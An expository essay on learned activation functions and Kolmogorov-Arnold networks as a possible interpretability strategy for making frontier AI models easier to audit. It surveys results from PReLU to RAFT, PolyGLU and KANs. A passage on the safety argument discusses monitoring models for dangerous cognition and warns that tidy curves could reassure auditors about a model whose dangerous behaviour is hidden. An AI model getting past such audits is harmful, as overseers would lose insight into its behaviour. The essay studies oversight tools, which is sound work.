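# Learned activation functions as a safety strategy for frontier AI models

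## Activation functions, learned curves and the cost of interpretability

An activation function is the nonlinear function that each neuron in an artificial neural network applies to its input. In most networks, the designers choose one function for every neuron before training, and training adjusts only the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each neuron responds to each of its inputs. A learned activation function has a few parameters of its own, which training adjusts along with the weights, so its final shape depends on the data. *Three Decades of Activations* (Kunc and Kléma, 2024) lists 400 activation functions and divides them into fixed functions and learned ones, which it calls adaptive.

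Engineers developed learned activation functions to make networks more accurate, and the idea of interpreting their curves is mostly a by-product. In *Transformers with Learnable Activation Functions*, Fang, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model with learned functions, found that the curves differed between layers, and suggested that their shapes could help people analyse large models. This idea could be extended into a safety strategy by building frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, with learned functions so that people can inspect what the models compute. Whether that is a good idea depends on what information the curves contain and what drawbacks they bring.

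### What a neuron computes

Present-day language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately.

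The feed-forward layer first multiplies the vector x by a weight matrix, which gives a longer vector. Each entry in the longer vector belongs to one neuron and is a weighted sum of that neuron's inputs, its pre-activation. The layer then applies the activation function f to every pre-activation, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original width:

FFN(x) = f(xW₁)W₂

f is the only nonlinear part of the layer. Without it, the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix, and the layer could only take weighted sums.

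The simplest common choice for f is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. GELU(z) = z·Φ(z) is a similar but smooth function, where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) derives it from a neuron that randomly multiplies its input by 1 or 0, with 1 more likely for larger inputs. GELU is the neuron's average output. An input of 1 gives about 0.84 and an input of −1 gives about −0.16.

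SwiGLU changes the layer as well as the curve. Each neuron takes two weighted sums, puts one through the function Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and multiplies the result by the other:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

The symbol ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. After 524,288 training steps on a task of filling in missing text, the SwiGLU model had a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU and 1.679 for GELU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the result, crediting it to "divine benevolence". According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted SwiGLU.

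Gating makes a neuron's activation curve harder to interpret. The output of a neuron in a ReLU or GELU layer depends on one number, so a single plot describes it completely. A SwiGLU layer multiplies the Swish of one number by a second number, so a plot of the Swish function shows only one of the two factors that determine the output.

### Three kinds of learned curve

The parametric ReLU, or PReLU, has one learned number, the slope a on the negative side:

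f(z) = z if z > 0, and f(z) = az if z ≤ 0

With a = 0 this is ReLU, and with a = 1 it is a straight line. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) started every slope at 0.25 and let training adjust it. In an image-recognition network, they tried one slope for each channel (a set of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image) and, separately, one slope for each layer, which added 13 numbers to the whole network. The training signal for a shared slope is the sum of the signals from all the units that share it, so the resulting curve is a compromise that may not suit any of them well.

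PReLU can only bend at zero. Molina, Schramowski and Kersting (2019), in *Padé Activation Units*, wanted a curve that could take almost any shape, and used a rational function, one polynomial divided by another. Plain polynomials tend to oscillate and to blow up for large inputs. Rational functions imitate ReLU, Swish and the other usual curves closely with few coefficients, but they have a fault of their own: where the denominator reaches zero, the output is undefined. Take the denominator 1 + bx with b = −1. At x = 1 it is zero and training breaks down. Molina and colleagues put an absolute value around everything except the leading 1:

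F(x) = P(x)/Q(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + … + a₅x⁵) / (1 + |b₁x + … + b₄x⁴|)

This safe denominator can never fall below 1. Molina and colleagues set the initial coefficients to copy leaky ReLU, and Fang and colleagues set theirs to copy GELU, so any departure from those shapes results from training.

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, moves the curve somewhere else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, took away both the weights and the neurons' activation functions. Every connection between a unit in one layer and a unit in the next, an edge, carries its own learned one-variable function instead, and the receiving unit only adds up what arrives. The name comes from a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold: any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region is a combination of one-variable functions and addition. Liu and colleagues write each edge function as

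φ(x) = u·silu(x) + v·(c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …)

where silu is the same function as Swish above and the Bs are B-splines, smooth bumps that each cover a few neighbouring stretches of the input range. Raising one coefficient c lifts the curve in one place and leaves the rest alone. Curves of order k on a grid of G intervals need G + k bumps. The usual order is 3, so the coarse grid of 2 that Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, used for most of their analysis needs five. With the coefficient u that makes six learned numbers per edge (v is redundant, because the cs can absorb it).

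### How many curves a large model would need

The formulas don't specify how many units share one curve. A layer, a group of neurons, a single neuron or a single edge may have its own curve. This choice, the granularity of the design, affects the model's size far more than the choice of formula does.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes an open model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 43,008 neurons in each feed-forward layer. The activation function in each layer has two learned numbers. The feed-forward layers have no gate, so each has two weight matrices, which together hold 2 × 8,192 × 43,008 weights, or about 705 million. Across the 80 layers, that comes to about 56 billion weights, or four fifths of the model.

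| One curve for each | Curves | Learned numbers per curve | Total | Compared with 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 80 | 2 | 160 | negligible |
| Layer, rational function | 80 | 9 | 720 | negligible |
| Neuron, rational function | 3,440,640 | 9 | about 31 million | 0.04% |
| Edge, coarse spline | about 56 billion | 6 | about 340 billion | 480% |

Fang and colleagues count nine coefficients, but the formula strictly has ten. Using ten would raise the per-neuron total to 34 million but would not change the conclusion.

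Molina and colleagues settled on one curve per layer because they expected that one per neuron could make networks considerably more complex and slower to train. For parameters at least, that worry shrinks to almost nothing in a large transformer. Each neuron in this model already has 8,192 incoming weights and 8,192 outgoing ones, and nine more hardly register. (Parameter count is a poor guide to speed, which is a separate matter.)

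Replacing the 56 billion feed-forward weights with edge functions would increase the model from 70 billion parameters to about 350 billion. With a finer grid of ten intervals, each edge needs 14 numbers, and the edges alone come to nearly 800 billion. Liu and colleagues argue that a KAN needs fewer units for the same job, but their evidence comes from small scientific problems. Alves and Vicente used fewer units in a language model by dropping the expansion step and running edges straight from the token's vector to another vector of the same width. At a width of 8,192, that comes to about 5.4 billion edges and 32 billion numbers, which would fit. But this design removes the 43,008 neurons, and the parameter count can't show whether the smaller layer would perform as well. Parameter count therefore rules out edge functions as a replacement for the existing weights at this size, but it doesn't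 rule out a separate curve for every neuron.

A person can read 160 numbers in a few minutes. At one curve per second, reading the per-neuron curves would take forty days without a break, and reading the edge functions would take nearly 1,800 years, so software would have to do most of that reading. But a reader can't learn much from the 160 numbers, because all 43,008 neurons in a layer share one curve, which doesn't distinguish a neuron involved in arithmetic from one involved in deceiving the user.

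### What a curve leaves out

A curve for each neuron would help with that only if individual neurons are worth studying, and there is a reason to think they might be. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that in a purely linear part of a network, one could rotate all the vectors, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get an identical model, so no single coordinate is special there. An activation function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. This gives training some incentive to align features (meaningful properties of the input) with individual neurons.

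Despite this incentive, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Elhage and colleagues judged in 2022 that neurons with a single clear meaning were rare in large language models.

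Their explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use one of these directions for each feature, with some interference between features. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a tiny network five features and two dimensions. When all the features were often present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

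This works because of the pentagon's geometry. If one feature is present at strength 1, it produces a false reading of about 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions and about −0.81 along each of the two far ones. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset cancels the 0.31. Two features present at once would make these readings unreliable, but that seldom happens when features are rare.

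A learned activation function describes what a neuron does with its weighted sum, but the sum has already mixed the features together. Suppose a city name and a date format each push a neuron's pre-activation up to 3. The learned curve gives the exact output at 3, which is the same in both cases. To find out which feature produced the 3, a reader has to go back to the weights and inputs, as with any ordinary network. Edge functions avoid the sum because each takes a single number, but that number is one coordinate of the token's vector, and a coordinate can also mix several features.

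### Built in or added afterwards

Learned activation functions belong to built-in interpretability, the attempt to design a model so that people can understand it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) groups KANs in this tradition with sparse decision trees and concept-bottleneck models, which pass their decisions through a layer of human-named concepts. In post-hoc interpretability, researchers take a finished model that wasn't designed to be understood, break it into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. The best-known tools for breaking a model into parts are sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a layer's activity into many rarely active features.

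Built-in methods can be exact. An edge function in a KAN is part of the model's computation, and one can remove or edit it. Alves and Vicente also drew curves for an ordinary feed-forward layer, by varying one input and holding the others at zero. Those curves looked about as nonlinear as the ones from their KAN, but the layer's inputs all interact, so the curve for one input changes when the others do.

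The drawback is that a developer who wants learned curves in a frontier model probably has to train it with them from the beginning, and accept whatever that does to its speed and quality. In preliminary experiments, Fang and colleagues found that the language model BERT did worse on later tasks if they changed its activation function after the main training run.

### Measuring the price

The interpretability tax is the extra compute, extra time or lost quality that a developer accepts to get a model that is easier to understand. The three usual ways to measure it can give different results.

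Throughput is the number of tokens the model processes per second on given hardware, in training or in use. Loss at equal training is each model's prediction error after both have trained on the same data for the same number of steps. The comparison is only meaningful if the models are the same size. *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration* (2024), for instance, made its ungated layers one and a half times as wide as its gated ones to equalize size, whereas Shazeer narrowed the gated layers.

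Fang and colleagues compared two models after equal training. The one with learned rational functions had a loss of 1.611 and the one with GELU had 1.645, so by this measure the learned functions improved performance. But the model with learned functions took about 16 hours to train on four GPUs, while the GELU model took about 12. With another four hours, the GELU model might have caught up.

The remaining measure deals with that by counting how much extra compute a design needs to reach the same loss as its rival. Slower speed and extra tokens multiply, so a design that runs at 80% of the normal speed and needs 10% more tokens takes 1.1/0.8 = 1.375 times as much machine time. The figure can also favour the new design. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter test model reached the final loss of a standard one with 30–40% fewer tokens, although they had changed the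 optimiser and several other things along with the activation function. This third measure is the most useful for a decision about a frontier model, because it converts fairly directly into money. It is also the most expensive to obtain, since it requires training both designs far enough to see where the losses meet. Alves and Vicente reported quality and time separately, because their runs did not use matched compute and some of their implementations used the hardware much better than others.

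### The safety argument

With these terms in place, the case for learned activation functions as a safety measure comes down to a chain of four claims:

1. People, or software working for them, can read the learned curves.
2. Reading the curves reveals what the model computes.
3. Knowing what the model computes exposes dangerous behaviour.
4. The price is bearable for the developers who would have to pay it.

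The first claim is the safest. A function of one variable has a graph, and software can compare millions of graphs.

The second is much harder, and superposition is only part of the reason. Alves and Vicente found that simple formulas fitted most of the busiest edge functions in their coarse-grid model almost perfectly, but they warn against treating those fits as laws the network has discovered. Almost any smooth curve looks like a cubic over a short enough range. A more basic problem is that the curves and the remaining weights describe the model completely, but so do an ordinary network's weights together with its fixed activation function, and nobody would call that understanding. The curves have to make the description easier to follow, which has to be tested by experiment.

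The third claim is a problem for every kind of interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among their field's goals, and say the field still has a long way to go towards most of them. The central question of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), is whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They doubt that current methods are enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they discuss the risk of false confidence from partial understanding. That risk is real here, because smooth, tidy-looking curves could reassure an auditor about a model whose dangerous behaviour lies in the way thousands of neurons combine.

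Developers can already study a finished standard model without losing any of its speed or quality. To justify any loss of either, learned activation functions would have to reveal something that developers could not find out by studying a standard model, or could find out only with more resources.

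## Learned activation curves from small networks to a BERT-size model

The early networks with learned activation functions were small enough that their designers could plot thousands of the learned curves, and in one case the designers already knew the rule the network was supposed to find. These networks are therefore a useful first test of whether people can learn anything from the curves.

### Curves for accuracy

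Agostinelli, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Activation Functions to Improve Deep Neural Networks*, gave every neuron its own curve. Their adaptive piecewise linear unit starts from ReLU and adds S hinges:

hᵢ(z) = max(0, z) + aᵢ¹·max(0, −z + bᵢ¹) + … + aᵢˢ·max(0, −z + bᵢˢ)

Neuron i has its own values of a and b. Each b is the point where a hinge begins, and the matching a controls the curve's slope to the left of that point. Five hinges add ten numbers per neuron. With enough hinges, the neuron can match any continuous curve made of straight pieces, as long as the curve equals z far to the right and has a constant slope far to the left.

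On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate fell from 12.56% with ReLU to 11.38% with learned curves. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 37.34% to 34.54%. To check that learning the curves mattered, Agostinelli and colleagues froze one-hinge curves at their random starting shapes, and the CIFAR-10 error went back up to 12.55%. They also tried leaky ReLU, which has a small fixed slope on the negative side, and picked the best of eight slopes for each dataset. Its error rates were 11.86% on CIFAR-10 and 35.82% on CIFAR-100. A single slope for the whole network therefore gave more than half of the reduction in error that thousands of separate curves gave.

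They then plotted up to 1,000 curves from each layer. The curves varied more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and varied most in a network trained to detect Higgs bosons in particle-collision data. In that network, they varied less towards the higher layers. Agostinelli and colleagues concluded that using one function for all neurons may be a poor choice, but they made no claim about what any particular neuron did.

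*PolyNeuron* (Hryniowski and Wong, 2018) replaced the hinges with a smooth spline, a curve that passes through a few control points. Training reshapes the curve by moving the points. Three points were enough, and using more made training much longer without reducing the error. On CIFAR-10 the splines brought the error down from 9.31% with ReLU to 8.68%, but Swish with a learned parameter did slightly better, at 8.60%. The paper makes claims only about accuracy, but its plots give a reason for caution in interpreting such curves. Most of the change came early in training, and the control points hardly moved sideways from where they began. Random starting weights made training unstable, so every curve began in the shape of a ReLU, and part of the finished curve's shape is left over from that start.

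The same problem affects the rational functions of Molina and colleagues, who used one curve per layer. Some of their learned curves were V-shaped. They described these as smoothed leaky ReLUs with the slope reversed, and found them unsurprising because every curve had started as a leaky ReLU. But a V shape carries some information about what a neuron computes, as an example below shows.

### Curves for understanding

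The full title of Goyal, Goyal and Lall (2019), in *Learning Activation Functions*, promises a new paradigm of understanding neural networks. They gave neurons polynomial activation functions with learned coefficients:

f(z) = a₀ + a₁z + a₂z² + …

Polynomial activations are supposed to make a network understandable because feeding one polynomial into another gives a polynomial. Apart from any final function that turns scores into probabilities, the whole network therefore multiplies out into one large polynomial in its inputs, which someone could in principle read term by term. For instance, a large coefficient on x₁x₄ would show that the first and fourth inputs act together.

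The large polynomial can have too many terms for anyone to read. Its degree is the product of the layers' degrees, and a polynomial of degree k in n inputs has up to (k + n)!/(k!·n!) terms. Goyal and colleagues predicted Boston house prices from 13 features using two hidden layers of degrees 4 and 2, which gives a polynomial of degree 8 with up to 203,490 terms. They also fitted a polynomial of that degree directly, with a method that pushes most coefficients to zero. The directly fitted polynomial had a test error of 3.06, against 3.98 for their network and 3.78 for a ReLU network. So the network wasn't needed in a case where the polynomial was small enough to write down. In a transformer with a width of 768, a single feed-forward layer of degree 3 would already have about 76 million terms for each output.

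Goyal and colleagues also link wider layers and larger weights to polynomials of higher degree. They offer this as a reason why wide networks can learn harder tasks and why penalties on large weights help networks generalise. This may help explain neural networks in general, but an auditor needs to understand one particular model. Training was also difficult because the training signal for the coefficient of zⁱ is proportional to zⁱ, so it can explode or vanish as z changes in scale. The researchers had to normalise each power separately (PolyNorm, a later function for language models, does something similar), and they found it practical to combine the polynomials with standard functions such as ReLU.

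*NEWRON* (Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2021) came closest to readable rules. Its neurons apply a separate learned function to each input and then add up the results, rather than applying one function to the sum. Each edge therefore has its own function, as in the Kolmogorov-Arnold networks that appeared three years later. In the simplest version, each function is a step between 0 and 1 at a learned threshold.

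They demonstrated this on MONK-2, an artificial dataset in which every example has six attributes with whole-number values from 1 to 4. The correct answer is "yes" if exactly two attributes equal 1. In the trained network, a step function on each attribute outputs 1 if the value is below 1.1, which means the attribute equals 1. The first neuron adds these outputs to count the attributes that equal 1. Two more neurons check whether the count is above 1.9 and whether it is below 2.1. The output neuron gives "yes" only if both checks succeed, so a person can read the rule "exactly two" from the thresholds. The network classified 100% of the test examples correctly, compared with 87.6% for a standard network with the same layers.

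This is the best interpretability result that any of these designs achieved, and it depended on the inputs. The threshold 1.1 makes sense because somebody had already defined the attributes and their values, but the feed-forward layer of a transformer receives hundreds or thousands of numbers that nobody defined. Even on ordinary tabular data, Siciliano and colleagues warn that the rules can become too long to use. They also found that the most readable version, which uses steps, was generally the least accurate, probably because it is harder to train.

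### A BERT-size model

Fang and colleagues used learned curves in a transformer of realistic size for its time. Their model, RAFT, has the architecture of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. RAFT has 12 layers, a width of 768 and about 110 million parameters. Each layer has one rational function with nine learned coefficients, for a total of 108. They trained RAFT and an otherwise identical GELU model on English Wikipedia for 23,000 steps.

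RAFT reached a validation perplexity of 5.00, against 5.18 for the GELU model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. RAFT was slower to train (about 16 hours against 12, on four A100 GPUs) but faster in use, at 3.3 steps per second against 2.9. Fang and colleagues attribute the faster speed to their specialised GPU code, so it doesn't show that rational functions need less computation than GELU.

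Fang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models, training them further on tasks from GLUE and SQuAD. GLUE is a collection of sentence-level tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a passage by marking the answer in the text. The researchers fine-tuned RAFT twice, once with the curves free to change and once with them frozen.

| Test | Training examples | GELU model | RAFT, curves free | RAFT, curves frozen |
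|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 100 | 48.07 | 53.38 | 53.78 |
| GLUE | 300 | 58.58 | 59.56 | 60.17 |
| GLUE | all | 78.70 | 79.40 | 79.28 |
| SQuAD | 100 | 12.72 | 11.81 | 12.19 |
| SQuAD | 300 | 22.11 | 19.49 | 19.00 |
| SQuAD | 500 | 26.46 | 26.68 | 26.27 |
| SQuAD | 1,000 | 34.58 | 36.69 | 35.98 |
| SQuAD | all | 72.33 | 74.45 | 74.38 |

RAFT did better on most rows, but its advantage varied oddly with the number of examples. Its largest advantage on GLUE came with the fewest examples, while on SQuAD it was behind until there were about 500. The scores are averages over six or ten fine-tuning runs, but they all start from the same two pre-trained models, so some of the difference could be due to chance in pre-training.

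After pre-training, the curves had moved away from GELU. None looked like a common activation function, and some went down as well as up. During fine-tuning, the curve in the top layer changed most and took a different shape for each task. Earlier studies using other methods had found that fine-tuning changes the top layers most, and RAFT's curves confirmed this with only nine numbers per layer.

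Judging by the table, however, these changes mattered little. With all the training data, freezing the curves lowered RAFT's score by 0.12 points on GLUE and 0.07 on SQuAD, so the model learned the tasks almost as well through its weights alone. An auditor who compared the curves before and after fine-tuning would see that the top layer's curve had changed shape, and might conclude that the new skill was in that change when most of it was in the weights.

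Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, fine-tuning only the curves (117 numbers, with one more function near the output) and the final classifier. With 100 examples, this approach and similar experiments with 117 ordinary bias terms came within 4 to 7 points of fine-tuning the whole GELU model. With all the data, neither kept up with full fine-tuning. So adjusting the curves can steer a model to some extent, but on small datasets adjusting an equal number of ordinary parameters can work about as well.

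Fang and colleagues found that the top layer's curve had become almost flat at zero on two of the GLUE tasks, which could be useful for an auditor to know. They suggest that the feed-forward part of that layer contributes little to those tasks and could be removed, but they leave its removal for future work. They also suggest checking whether layers with similar curves handle similar aspects of language. Overall, they judge that the shapes need further analysis before anyone can interpret them.

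### What a curve can show

An activation curve shows how a neuron's output depends on its pre-activation. Suppose a neuron's weights measure the tone of a review, so that its pre-activation z is 2 for warm praise, −2 for an angry complaint and 0 for a neutral description. A ReLU neuron outputs 2, 0 and 0, so it detects praise. If the neuron has instead learned the U-shaped curve f(z) = z², it outputs 4, 4 and 0, so it responds to strong feeling of either kind but doesn't distinguish praise from complaint.

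An ordinary network can do something similar with two ReLU neurons that have opposite weights, since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. But then a reader has to find that pair among thousands of neurons and notice that the next layer has similar weights for both. A learned curve shows the same behavior in one plot, and software could find every U-shaped neuron in a model in seconds. This is probably the strongest argument that learned curves make networks easier to interpret.

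We assumed in the example that the neuron is related to tone, but the plot doesn't show this. The curve would be the same if z were 2 for French text and −2 for chess notation.

U-shaped curves could even make it harder to tell what a neuron responds to. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for all negative inputs, whereas a U-shaped neuron can respond to one feature through negative inputs and another through positive ones. That gives training another way to produce polysemantic neurons. In the pentagon of features in superposition that Elhage and colleagues found, ReLU set false readings of about −0.81 to zero. The curve z² would turn each of them into a positive signal of about 0.65, so a network with such curves would have to arrange its features differently.

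A reader also needs to know which part of the curve the neuron uses. If z is positive for every text the model processes, the left arm of the U has no effect, and the neuron behaves like one whose output only rises as z increases. A plot of the curve should therefore come with a histogram of the neuron's pre-activations.

### The same network with different curves

A further difficulty is that the curve isn't unique. Take the neuron with f(z) = z², double all its incoming weights, and replace the curve with z²/4. An input that used to give z = 2 and an output of 4 now gives z = 4 and an output of 16/4 = 4. The new curve is four times lower at every point, but the network computes exactly what it did before. In general, for any number c other than zero,

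f(w·x) = g(cw·x), where g(z) = f(z/c)

Setting c = −1 mirrors the curve, so a neuron whose output rises with z becomes one whose output falls. One can also halve the curve's height and double the outgoing weights. If the neuron adds a bias (a constant) to its weighted sum, one can also slide the curve sideways.

Ordinary ReLU networks have some of this freedom too, since doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones doesn't change the output, but their activation function stays the same. With polynomials or rational functions, every rescaled copy of a curve belongs to the same family, so training could have ended at any of them. Which one it reaches depends partly on technical settings. Agostinelli and colleagues had to penalise large values of the curve coefficients, a, because training could otherwise produce huge coefficients balanced by tiny weights. Their formula removes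 part of the freedom by fixing the slope on the far right at 1.

So a curve's height, its steepness and whether it rises or falls mean little without the weights around it. Rescaling doesn't change other properties, such as the number of times the curve switches between rising and falling. For example, it can make a U-shaped curve wider, flatter or upside down, but not straight. To compare curves properly, software would first have to put them on a common scale, for instance by dividing each neuron's pre-activations and outputs by their typical size.

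This affects two observations about RAFT. Fang and colleagues noticed that many layers had curves with similar shapes but different slopes on different tasks, but rescaling alone can produce a difference in slope. The flat curve in the top layer is also ambiguous, because the next weight matrix could multiply a small output back up. Their reading may well be correct, since fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little. Researchers could confirm it by measuring the layer's final output, or by deleting the layer's feed-forward part and testing the model. They could run either check on a model with GELU too.

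### Models the size of GPT-2

For several years the evidence that learned curves improve language models consisted largely of single training runs. Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim (2025), in *Polynomial, Trigonometric, and Tropical Activations*, provided something better. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, five times with each of several functions. Their Hermite function is a cubic polynomial, written in a form that makes it easy to start training with signals of a steady size. The Fourier function is a sum of cosine waves. The tropical function takes the largest of several straight lines:

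f(z) = max(a₀, a₁ + z, a₂ + 2z, …, a₆ + 6z)

The average validation perplexity was 19.32 with GELU, 19.03 with the tropical function, 18.97 with Fourier and 18.82 with Hermite. All three improvements are statistically significant, though the Hermite runs varied a lot. None of the tropical function's lines slopes downwards, so its curve can never form a U, but its improvement was still more than half as large as the Hermite function's. Much of the benefit of learned curves may therefore come from small adjustments of shape, from which someone reading the curves would learn very little.

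Learning the shape doesn't always help. *IGLU* (2026) tested an activation function similar to GELU, with one shape parameter, in a model of the same size. Learning the parameter during training gave a perplexity of 15.71, which was no better than the best fixed value.

Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim also report a mathematical argument for polynomial activation functions, which under certain conditions make a network identifiable. This means that the function the network computes determines its parameters, apart from a finite number of alternatives such as reorderings of the neurons. That would help an auditor, because the model would have essentially one correct description. But the weights and learned coefficients can't be identifiable together unless something fixes the scale, because the rescaling described above gives infinitely many sets of parameters for the same function.

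These models appear to share activation curves among neurons. In an image network with 28 million parameters, the Hermite function added only 72 coefficients, enough for 18 curves. Apertus also shares its function, xIELU, within each layer.

### Curves that change with the token

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Expressive Feedforward Layers*, developed a design at ByteDance in which a neuron has no single curve at all. Their Mixture of Activations applies several fixed functions, such as GELU, Swish and ReLU, to the same pre-activations and adds the results in proportions that depend on the token:

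FFN(x) = (π₁(x)·σ₁(xW₁) + π₂(x)·σ₂(xW₁) + …)W₂

The σs are the fixed functions, and each π is a number that a small gate computes from the token's vector x. Suppose a layer mixes only ReLU and squared ReLU, and a neuron's pre-activation is 2. The output is 2 if the gates put all the weight on ReLU, 4 if they put it all on squared ReLU, and 3 if they split it evenly. Because the same pre-activation can give different outputs for different tokens, a plot of output against pre-activation would be a cloud of points.

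Wang and colleagues also tried using the same learned mixture for every token, which does give each layer a fixed curve. In models with 0.12 billion parameters, this version had a loss 0.003 higher than the baseline in ungated layers and up to 0.016 lower than SwiGLU in gated ones. The best token-dependent version had a loss 0.029 lower than SwiGLU and, in a larger model, took only 2% more time per training step. Token-dependent mixtures kept most of their advantage in models with up to 2 billion parameters.

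In a model with 0.25 billion parameters, the gates' proportions differed between tokens in every layer, with about half the variance of random gates on average. So the version a developer would choose for its performance also has no fixed curve. An auditor could record the gates instead, since there are only a few numbers per token in each layer, and they might be informative. But all the neurons in a layer share the same mixture, so the gates don't make individual neurons any easier to interpret.

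### One curve for each neuron

The closest thing to a large language model with per-neuron curves is the model in *PolyGLU* (Medeiros, 2026), which an independent researcher trained on a budget of about $346. It is a gated model with 597 million parameters, and each neuron has learned preferences among ReLU, tanh (an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1), Swish and GELU. A small gate in each layer computes a second set of preferences from the average of the text's vectors and adds it to those of every neuron in the layer. By the end of training, nearly every choice was all-or-nothing.

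Medeiros mapped the preferred activation function of each of the 114,688 neurons. GELU was the most common in the earliest layers, at 35–40% of neurons, and tanh was the most common in the deep layers, at 50–65%. Medeiros suggests that different depths need different nonlinear functions.

This map may not show an auditor which functions the neurons really apply, because it includes only the neurons' own preferences and leaves out the gate. For the first half of training, a coding error held those preferences close to zero, and the gate learned to make nearly all-or-nothing choices without them. Medeiros reports that routing entropy during later fine-tuning was ln 4, the highest possible value for four options. If that figure describes the neurons' own preferences, as seems likely, those preferences were almost evenly balanced, and the map shows slight leanings that the gate could easily override.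 The benchmark scores don't show whether the design improves performance, because the comparison model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained on 3,600 times as much text.

*SG-Blend* (2025) interpolates between GELU and a variant of Swish. Its per-neuron version scored 76.91, nearly the same as GELU's 76.98. The paper's language model has only about 25 million parameters. Nobody appears to have published a language model of GPT-2's size or larger in which every neuron has its own freely learned curve.

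That leaves the most relevant version of the safety proposal untested. A university group could train two small GPT-2 models, one with a rational function per neuron and one with GELU, and test whether the learned curves help people predict what individual neurons do.

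## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks as language models

Researchers have examined language models with a separate curve on every edge more closely than ones with a curve for every neuron, though a curve on every edge sounds even less practical. Alves and Vicente trained a small chatbot of this kind, called a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), and measured all 884,736 of its edge functions. KANs began as a tool for finding scientific formulas. A KAN can be completely readable when it learns a formula, for reasons that mostly don't apply to language.

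### From a network to a formula

For a function of two variables, the theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold gives this decomposition:

f(x, y) = Φ₁(φ₁(x) + ψ₁(y)) + … + Φ₅(φ₅(x) + ψ₅(y))

All fifteen functions on the right take a single number. The theorem guarantees that they exist, but they can be too jagged for any network to learn. A 1989 paper co-authored by Tomaso Poggio dismissed the theorem as irrelevant to learning. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Ziming Liu, a physics student at MIT, tried such two-layer networks in early 2024 and got poor results. His adviser, Max Tegmark, then suggested adding more layers, which helped. A KAN still uses one-variable functions and addition, but its functions are all smooth and it can have any number of layers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can represent a given function.

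Liu and colleagues demonstrate how to read a KAN on data from the function exp(sin(πx) + y²). An imaginary user who doesn't know the formula goes through four steps:

1. Train a network that is larger than necessary, with two inputs, five middle units and one output. It has 15 edges. One penalty shrinks the edge functions, and another concentrates what remains on a few edges.
2. Delete every middle unit whose incoming or outgoing functions are all close to zero. This removes four of the five units and leaves three edges.
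3. Compare the three remaining curves with a list of known functions, allowing for stretching and shifting. They match a sine, a square and an exponential.
4. Put those functions in place of the curves and train the few remaining constants.

The result is exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), the original formula with π rounded to two decimals. Tegmark described the aim to Quanta Magazine as "a formula you can write down on a T-shirt".

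Even on small problems, KANs don't always yield simple formulas. Liu and colleagues trained KANs to predict the signature of a knot, a whole number that mathematicians use to tell knots apart, from 17 other properties. A KAN with about 200 parameters was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 78% for an earlier DeepMind network with about 300,000. The sizes of the edge functions showed which three properties mattered most. But when they converted KANs with these three inputs into formulas, the most accurate formula (84.0%) had about two dozen constants inside nested sines, tangents and exponentials. Mathematicians working with DeepMind had already found a short fraction that is right 83.1% of the time. The KAN produced something similar only after Liu and colleagues assumed that the answer was a ratio of polynomials.

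A KAN can also be too compact for a reader to follow easily. For the formula that adds two velocities in relativity, (u + v)/(1 + uv), Liu and colleagues designed a five-layer network by hand, but training and pruning found one with two layers. It most likely uses the identity

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

Physicists know this trick, but someone who didn't might study the three curves for a long time without recognizing it. Liu and colleagues remark that compressing information into a smaller space can make interpretation subtle. Unlucky random starting values can also leave the network larger than the problem needs.

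### The scaling claim

Liu and colleagues also argue that KANs improve faster than ordinary networks as they grow. In their theory, the test error of a KAN with the usual cubic splines falls in proportion to N^(−4), where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters would divide the error by 16.

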